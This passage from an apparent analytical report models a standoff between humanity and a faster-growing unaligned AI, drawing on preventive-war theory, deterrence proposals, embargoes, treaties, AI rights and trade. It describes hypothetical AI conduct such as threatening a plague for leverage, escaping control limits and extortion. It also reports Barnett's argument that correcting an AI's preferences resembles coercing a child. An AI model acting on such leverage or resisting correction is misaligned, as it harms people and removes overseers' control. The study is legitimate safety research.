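| Soviet Union, 1950–1973 | 4.8% | 3.9% | from 26% to 30% |
| Soviet Union, 1973–1990 | 1.6% | 3.0% | from 30% to 26% |
| China, 1980–2024 | about 9% | about 2.6% | from 6% to 39% |

The Soviet economy was always much smaller than America's, yet by the 1970s Soviet nuclear forces roughly matched American ones. The Soviet Union spent a much larger part of its output on arms, perhaps 15% in the 1980s. China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades while the United States had thousands. Both cases suggest that a side with a small share of total output can keep an effective deterrent, although it may have to spend heavily on arms.

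The United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union but chose containment instead. It built up its forces, formed alliances and joined its allies in restricting exports of advanced technology. From 1972 the two rivals also limited their weapons by treaty. After 1973 Soviet leaders saw their country's share shrink. They tried reform, signed further arms treaties and gave up their empire in Eastern Europe without attacking the West.

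China's rise is a better match for share drift, because its economy grew about six percentage points a year faster than America's for decades. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy overtook America's in the 2010s. For most of that time the United States traded with and invested in China, and in 2001 it accepted China into the World Trade Organization. It turned to tariffs in 2018 and to broad controls on advanced chips in 2022, but neither country attacked the other.

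This is what the condition predicts when war would destroy more than half of what both sides value. It confirms the condition only weakly, since there are just two cases and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended differently. Evidence from before nuclear weapons is less reassuring. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) compares twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy decided the outcome. War was likely if that state planned to win by rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely if it planned to wear its enemy down. This fits the inequality, since a state planning a quick victory expects less destruction than one planning a long war.

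The kind of government may also matter. According to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (2011), no democracy has ever started a preventive war, and declining democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, found allies or strengthened themselves. That claim depends on which wars count as preventive, because *Putin's Preventive War* includes Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt.

States are an imperfect comparison for other reasons. American and Chinese leaders both want their own populations to survive, and each country's people can live well if the other grows. A state's population can't double in a month, as an AI population might. China grew fast partly by catching up, so American leaders could expect the gap in growth rates to narrow, and for years many of them hoped China would become more like the United States. A human side facing an unaligned AI would have less reason to expect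 either change. It might also believe that its share of resources at the end of the standoff would permanently determine how much of the galaxy it owned, which no one believed about countries' shares of world output in 2024.

### Deterring growth itself

The human side could try to stop its rival from growing by threatening war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains a result by Debs and Monteiro that suggests this might work. If a state can fully observe its rival's military investments, and these take time to pay off, the investments never lead to war, because the rival knows the state would attack before they were finished and so doesn't make them. Preventive wars therefore require uncertainty, such as when a state keeps a weapons programme secret or ambiguous.

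However, the human side has to be willing to carry out the threat. If war would destroy more than half of everything, the human side would always prefer some division to fighting. This destructiveness helps keep the peace, but it also means that the declining side can credibly threaten war over growth only if it expects very harsh terms later, as in Fearon's model.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a smaller threat. It was designed for states that deter each other's AI projects, not for a standoff between humans and an AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate its reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. No superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. They argue that, with suitable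 stabilising measures, this impulse could become a system of deterrence.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the deterrence argument into steps. In this argument, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China therefore sabotages the project, or threatens to, and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The paper separates the prediction that this will happen from the recommendation that states try to bring it about, and notes that critics have confused the two.

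Several critics doubt that the scheme would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it depends on whether states can see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which is harder than its designers admit. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical of the parallel with nuclear deterrence. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that the prize is too large for sabotage to deter anyone. This could be true even of a finite prize. If success is worth ten times what a sabotaged project would cost, a 10% chance of escaping sabotage is enough to make the project worth attempting (own calculation).

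The last objection is somewhat weaker in a standoff with an unaligned AI. With a growth gap of two percentage points, a year of extra growth moves the shares by at most half a percentage point, so no single project offers a decisive gain. The objection about observation is somewhat stronger, because growth happens in thousands of factories and in software that outsiders can't see, which also leaves no single project to sabotage. And an unaligned AI in a standoff can already strike back, whereas the proposal aims to stop a project before it gives anyone that power.

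### Embargoes and limits on expansion

A threat of embargo is easier to believe because the human side only has to stop selling, although getting every human company to join would be difficult, as earlier sections described. Chips are probably the best target, since the most advanced ones come from very few factories. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, as one estimate cited earlier suggests, an AI that could neither buy nor build new ones would have half of its effective stock left after about two years (own calculation). The human side could count the chips leaving its own factories, but it would have more trouble finding a factory that its rival had built underground.

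Denying the AI energy is harder to enforce but easier to check. An AI that makes its own solar panels needs no supplier, but all the power it uses ends up as heat, which satellites can detect. Heat shows how much energy a data centre uses, not how efficiently it uses it. If better software let the AI do twice as much with the same power, its influence could grow without any change in the measured heat.

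An embargo can also provoke the attack that deterrence is meant to prevent. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders could see that their fleet would run out of fuel, and they attacked within months. A successful embargo makes the unaligned side the declining one, which gives it a reason to attack before it weakens further. Controls that slow its growth to the human rate would be safer than controls that make it shrink, although people may not be able to control its growth that precisely.

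The human side might instead draw a line and threaten force if the AI builds beyond it. This threat is weakest against small steps, such as an AI asking for one more hectare of land at a time. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military power. If each small concession shifts the chance of victory only slightly, the states never fight. One state keeps demanding as much as the other will accept, and the other gives way each time. In Powell's version, fighting is certain only if a concession raises one side's chance of victory by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of everything that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, that is a jump of 25 percentage points.

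Clear boundaries help against this. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that opponents can limit a war by stopping at conspicuous places, such as a coastline, where any crossing clearly shows that the agreement is over. Humans and AIs may lack such places because an AI might have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory. A border would also be easy to watch, but it would do little about growth inside the territory. Limits on self-improvement have no similarly conspicuous stopping place, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise there, since even a little self-improvement would shift power slightly.

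### Treaties that fix shares

Two sides facing a shift in power could bargain over power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) extends the standard model by letting them divide the weapons and other resources that determine who would win a war, as well as territory. The rising side can then hand over part of its future strength in advance, which makes its promise to keep the deal believable because it would no longer gain by breaking it. In this model war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. Chadefaux gives as real examples demilitarised zones, the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear weapons.

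The simplest such treaty for share drift would have the faster-growing side hand over its extra growth every year, losing its whole growth advantage. If an unaligned AI grew two percentage points faster per year, it would have to give up about 2% of what it owned each year if it held 1% of all resources, and about 1% if it held half (own calculation). A treaty might instead let shares move to an agreed limit and then hold them there.

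Chadefaux explains why bargains over power can still fail. Third parties may interfere, and a human government that gave up weapons to satisfy an AI might need them against another government. Domestic politics can block a deal that would benefit both sides. Bargains can also fail when a resource has several uses. In his basic model, weapons are useful only for fighting, so a side that hands them over loses nothing else. But computers run hospitals and factories as well as weapons, so a side that surrendered a tenth of them would lose much more than military strength. He also shows that bargaining over the sources of power can break down if one side cares more about the future than the other. People and an AI with very distant goals would probably differ in this way.

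States have tried fixed ratios. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the proportion 5:5:3. It was easy to verify because battleships are hard to hide, and it held for over a decade. Japan, which wanted a larger fleet, announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. A treaty on shares of everything would be much harder to check, since it would have to cover software and inventions as well as hardware. Like the treaties on space described earlier, it would also need the AI systems that enforce it to be loyal to both parties.

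A more modest treaty could protect each side's ability to retaliate without limiting its share. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against ballistic missiles, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The United States withdrew in 2002. Humans and an unaligned AI could similarly agree not to build defences that would let the larger side attack safely. The human side might still lose share, but it would keep the means to deter an attack on what it had. Inspectors could count interceptors, though they would struggle to rule out a secret way of disabling the other side's weapons.

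### Threats from an AI that does not mind the destruction

The guarantee that peace is possible once war destroys half of everything depends on both sides minding the loss. An unaligned AI might not. A plague that killed most people could destroy nearly everything the human side cares about and nothing that the AI does. If war destroys a fraction a of what the declining human side values and b of what the AI values, the condition for war becomes

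p × (1 − a) + D × (1 − q) × (1 − b) > 1

With the earlier chances of victory, a war that destroyed half of what each side valued could not be worth starting. If it destroyed half of what people valued and nothing that the AI valued, the left side would be 1.015, and the human side would do slightly better by attacking at once (own calculation). The AI could demand more later because the destruction would not affect anything it valued, so people would have more to fear from waiting.

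The same indifference helps the AI in bargaining by raising the least it will accept. Suppose the human side would win a war nine times out of ten, but the war would destroy 80% of everything it values. It would then accept any peace that left it more than 18%. If the AI minds the destruction just as much, it would accept anything above 2%. If it doesn't mind, its minimum rises to 10%. Either way, an AI that could make one final demand might get 82%, because the most it can extract depends on how much the human side fears the war (own example).

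An unaligned AI's indifference to human deaths also makes its threat to release a plague easier to believe. It would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, whereas a government that threatens a war in which its own people would die has a strong reason to back down at the last moment, and its opponents know this. The human side could threaten to destroy the unaligned AI's machines in return, but the unaligned AI may doubt that an AI serving people would bomb data centres next to the survivors' cities.

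This has a limit, because an AI that minded no loss at all could not be deterred, and there would be no standoff. An AI that wants paperclips cares about its factories even if it cares nothing for people, so it will be reluctant to start a war in which it loses them. The human side can threaten those factories, and it can make its own people harder to kill with vaccines, shelters and settlements far apart. In the example above, halving the human loss from 80% to 40% would raise the smallest share people would accept from 18% to 54%, and the AI could demand no more than 46% (own calculation). But this protection would also weaken the AI's ability to deter an attack, and the AI might want to strike before the shelters were finished.

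## Whether a smaller share of a larger total is a loss

Suppose the human side starts with 99 units of resources and the unaligned side with 1. The total then grows a billionfold, roughly what capturing all the sun's energy might allow, and the human share falls from 99% to 1%. The human side ends with 1 billion units, about ten million times its starting amount, and the unaligned side ends with 99 billion. If shares had stayed constant, the human side would have ended with 99 billion units (own calculation). People would be richer than any society in history, but almost all resources would go toward ends they did not choose.

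### How value rises with resources

In this case, people lose nearly everything or nearly nothing to share drift, depending on how much good can come from extra resources. The table compares what people gain with what they would have gained at a constant 99% share (own calculation).

| How value rises with resources | Part of the possible gain that people still get |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 1% |
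| By the same amount with each doubling | 78% |
| Levels off | over 99.9999% |

The last row assumes that value equals x/(x + 1), where x is the human side's resources as a multiple of what it started with. The human side then starts with half of all possible value, and a ten-millionfold increase in resources adds almost all the rest.

Most people want only so much for their own lives. Assadi notes that extra wealth usually adds less and less to a person's wellbeing, and often even each doubling adds less than the one before. Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's wellbeing, think twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes such cosmic-scale values as very unusual today and more likely among altruists.

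Preferences for resources in proportion to their amount might not stay unusual. Forethought suggests that long reflection with AI advisers could lead more people to them, and that very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires take the most resources to satisfy. Some of those desires are selfish. Someone who wants as many copies of himself as possible, for example, has proportional preferences. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be only ten times as common among people with such preferences as among people in general. On that guess, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, 99% of the people who minded most about losing share would mind for reasons other than altruism.

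People who disagree about this would also disagree about whether to fight. A war might keep the human share at 99% if the human side won and leave it with nothing if it lost. People who value resources in proportion to their quantity should prefer that war to a peaceful decline even if the chance of losing were almost 99%, whereas people whose values level off as in the table should refuse it if the chance of losing exceeded about one in ten million (own calculations, ignoring what the war itself destroys).

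All this assumes that the number of people stays the same. If the population also grew ten-millionfold, the average person would be no richer. Population growth of 1% a year would take about 1,600 years to reach that size, but people who existed as software and doubled their numbers every month could do it in two years (own calculation). In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi argues that people live far above subsistence today because economies grow faster than populations, and that digital minds are so easy to copy that this could end even if most people wanted it to continue.

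### Protecting what a group already holds

Assadi's paper is about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. He says in the interview that its inhabitants will probably find it reasonable, but that is weak evidence in its favour, because competition would have shaped their preferences too.

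The three conditions he names, mentioned earlier, would each prevent it in a different way:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong coordination could let several powers hold back together without a common ruler. Assadi's small-scale example is the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, whose fishers shared out and policed their own fishing spots.
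- A strong defensive advantage could let each group live as it likes, whatever the others do.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, must therefore put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get it below 5%, they would need to give each condition about a 63% chance. These figures are this report's own examples and set aside extinction.

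In a deterrence standoff, neither side can force the other to obey, so a world government would need both to agree. Coordination would require a treaty of the kind already described, which the faster-growing side has little reason to sign. The remaining option is defence, which doesn't need the rival's consent. Competition forces a group to copy its rivals' methods only if they could otherwise take what it has. If they can't, the group can farm inefficiently or refuse cruel technologies and still exist a thousand years later, though it will be smaller relative to its rivals.

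Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere, but for thousands of years they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. Distance protected the Andamanese, and some still live as hunter-gatherers today.

He doubts that this can be relied on in future. It is unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence, and people might have to consume less now for security in the distant future, which they may be unwilling to do. The Andamanese lost their protection once outsiders built better ships, so a defence that works against today's rival may fail against a more inventive one.

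Even a perfect defence protects only what a group has already claimed. Islanders whom the sea protected from farmers still gained no land on the continents. If the human side only defended its original 99 units while the total grew a billionfold, it would end with about a billionth of everything (own calculation). To finish with even 1%, it has to keep claiming new resources, which means competing with the unaligned AI on speed.

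Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term *value erosion* for the danger that competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. Assadi explains that this can happen even if the future still has value, as long as it falls far short of the best that was possible. A drop from 99% to 1% of resources is value erosion if value rises in proportion to resources, but not if value levels off early.

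The human side could also lose things of value while keeping its share, because competition can change what people want. If it gave up leisure, music and concern for its digital workers to keep pace with its rival, it might hold its 99% but have little left worth protecting. Assadi mentions Nick Bostrom's extreme case, in which digital minds lose consciousness because being conscious doesn't help them compete.

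### The case for peaceful AI growth

Some writers don't regard a falling human share as a disaster. Matthew Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans lose most of their relative wealth, status and authority, but AIs do not kill them, steal from them or make the planet uninhabitable. Barnett compares this to the decline of landowning aristocrats, who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within a century or two. Many of them still grew richer by investing in industry, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

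Barnett argues that morally it shouldn't matter whether a mind is biological. Parents let their children grow up, become powerful and pursue their own goals. If an AI has the mental capacities that entitle a human adult to freedom, he sees no reason to deny it the same. He also imagines parents who engineer a child to serve them and rewrite its preferences whenever it wants something else. Most people would find that horrifying, and he thinks the usual aim of alignment resembles it.

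Whether a smaller share is a loss depends largely on what unaligned AIs turn out to be like. Barnett doubts that they will want anything as dull as paperclips. He expects them to have complex preferences and probably to be conscious, since consciousness is widespread among animals and seems to accompany the abilities needed to perceive and plan. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that they will probably share human moral concepts. One commenter on his 2025 essay replied that an AI might have sophisticated abilities but no experiences, in which case satisfying its preferences might have no value. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle this.

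Even if unaligned AIs deserve freedom, it doesn't follow that they should have whatever share they can win by growing fastest. A principle of equal treatment would give them a fair share, but it is hard to say what share is fair for a mind that can copy itself overnight. The same concern for digital minds would also be a reason to want an unaligned AI to grow more slowly if it pulled ahead by running programs that suffer.

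There is also a practical argument for granting AIs legal freedoms. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that these freedoms would give AIs a way to pursue their goals openly, and so less reason to deceive people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops a similar idea with game theory. In its model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

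Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage. The two sides can then trade, and each earns 3 per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only if the discount is small. An endless series of exchanges is worth 3 divided by the discount per exchange, which exceeds 5,000 only if each exchange counts more than 99.94% as much as the one before (own calculation). At a discount of 1% a year, an AI that traded every hour would easily meet that condition, but one that traded once a year would not.

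There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

But they also argue that AIs should have no right to improve themselves or reproduce, because an AI population that grew too fast would upset the balance that makes trade attractive. Self-improvement and reproduction are two of the main ways an unaligned side could gain share. Human courts could make AI contracts and property depend on obeying these limits, but in a standoff the AI could ignore them on its own territory if it was willing to lose the trade.

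### Wealth without power

The comparison with aristocrats is less comforting than it first appears, because owners who depend on others to respect their property stay rich only as long as that respect lasts. Barnett concedes that violence sometimes broke out against aristocrats. In Russia in 1917, the new government took landowners' estates without compensation.

In a reply to Barnett's 2025 essay, Lukas Finnveden doubted that the same shift would happen peacefully with AIs. The aristocrats' share shrank because other people earned wages. AIs can copy themselves, so competition among the copies would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Humans would also start out owning all the wealth. Barnett answered that AI wages could stay above that level for a time, or indefinitely if regulation limited the supply of AIs. Finnveden's objection is weaker in a standoff, because the unaligned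 side already owns resources and can grow by reinvesting the income from them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade stops protecting people once they have nothing to offer. Human labour might remain useful even after AIs become better at everything, as long as AI time is too valuable to spend on some tasks. If human labour stopped being useful, AIs might still buy resources from people, but only until they had all they wanted. The human side of a standoff also owns AIs and factories, so it has more to sell than labour. Whether it could still retaliate against theft probably matters more than trade does.

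AIs might respect the property of weaker owners because each generation of AI will be obsolete one day, and so has an interest in a rule against robbing the obsolete. This incentive is strongest among many AIs with different goals. A single AI that passed its goals on to each successor would have little need for such a rule, because it would expect its successors to look after those goals.

Some goods would become scarcer for people even if nobody stole anything. If all the land on Earth keeps the same fraction of the world's total value, its price rises a billionfold along with that total, while human wealth rises only about ten-millionfold. People could then buy 99% less land with everything they owned than before (own calculation). The amount they can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of total wealth, not on their absolute wealth. People who already own land can stay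 where they are, but tenants may be outbid by data centres. The supply of energy can grow, so its price need not rise in this way. During a shortage, though, an AI that earns more from a unit of electricity than a household can pay will get the electricity.

A small share also weakens people's position when the two sides bargain. In the earlier example, a war destroys a fifth of everything, and the human side's chance of winning equals its share. If that share falls from 99% to 1%, the least the human side would accept instead of fighting falls from 79% of everything to 0.8% (own calculation).

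Ordinary people could also lose bargaining power within human society. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence without any takeover, stress that governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AIs fill those roles, people may keep their legal rights but have less to bargain with when someone wants to change the law.

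A side with a smaller share of resources can still have leverage, though. Assadi estimates that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul. A small human side could also matter as an ally if the unaligned side consisted of several rival AIs. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes how species in an ecosystem specialise in countering whichever competitor is most common, which stops any one of them from taking over. He compares this to people banding together against someone who is about to seize power.

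### What the other 99% is worth to people

So far, the comparison has counted resources the unaligned AI controls as worthless to people. That is right if the AI's goal is to make paperclips, but perhaps not if it has other goals. Suppose value is proportional to resources, and a unit the AI controls is worth some fraction of a unit humans control. The table shows how much value is left when the human share falls to 1% (own calculation).

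| Worth of a unit in the AI's hands | Total value compared with a constant 99% human share |
|---|---|
| 50% of a human unit | 51% |
| 10% | 11% |
| Nothing | 1% |
| A harm equal to 1% of a human unit | 0.01% |
| A harm equal to 10% | −9% |

If the unaligned side holds 99% of all resources, its actions matter far more than anything people do with their 1%. A slight harm from each unit of those resources is enough to cancel all the good on the human side.

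Unaligned AI may still create some value. Forethought points out that agents with almost any goal will gather knowledge, build complex systems and satisfy preferences, and some of these things may be good in themselves. But an agent that wants something only as a means produces less of it than one that wants it for its own sake. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a collector who wants as many as possible.

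Human control may also not be much better than AI control. Forethought argues that only a narrow range of futures would be among the best, and that people who reflected freely would probably end up with very different values. It finds two possibilities more plausible than the common view that humans would converge on the same values while AIs would not. Either hardly anyone converges, or humans and AIs both do, because something about the world draws them to the same conclusions. In both cases, whether humans or AIs are in control matters less than the common view suggests. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects altruism to survive competition, but only as a minority value among egoists, companies and states. Altruists might therefore control only a small part of a 99% human share. If that share fell to 1%, they would lose nearly all of their part, but much of what humans lost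 would never have gone to what altruists valued.

### Trade between value systems

People could also try to buy some of what they want from the unaligned side. Forethought imagines a society where most people have common-sense values and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other galaxy they can reach, so both get a future close to the best they can imagine. If value levels off as resources grow, a 1% share is generous. One per cent of the 10²² stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe would fill hundreds of millions of Milky Ways (own calculation).

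Trade works when the two sides want different things. People may care especially about the solar system, while a paperclip-maximising AI would be equally satisfied with matter elsewhere, so people could offer it a larger amount of distant matter in exchange for matter nearby. The two sides may also differ in patience or attitude to risk. Sometimes one use of resources can serve two sets of values, as when a society makes its members both blissful and wise. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make such deals easier to find and to enforce.

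It gives much less reason for hope when both sides value resources in proportion to their amount and each has one favourite use for them, because matter that becomes paperclips cannot also become happy people. Trade therefore helps these sides the least, even though they lose the most when their share of resources shrinks.

Preventing harm may be an exception, because it can take few resources. Suppose the unaligned AI's programs suffer, and running painless ones instead would use an extra 0.5% of its resources. If people owned 1% of all resources, they could compensate the AI for the change with about half of what they own. If the painless programs used more than about an extra 1% of the AI's resources, people would not own enough to compensate it (own calculation).

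A willingness to pay also invites extortion. An AI with no other reason to cause suffering might start causing it, or threaten to, once it learned that people would pay it to stop. Forethought warns that carrying out such threats even occasionally could destroy much of the future's value, because on many views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do.

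Forethought adds that any bargain depends on each party's power and on what happens if they fail to agree, both of which change over time. When the unaligned side held only 1% of resources, people could have obtained the painless programs by giving up about 0.005% of what they owned (own calculation). The AI would have wanted more for a promise that also bound it as it grew.
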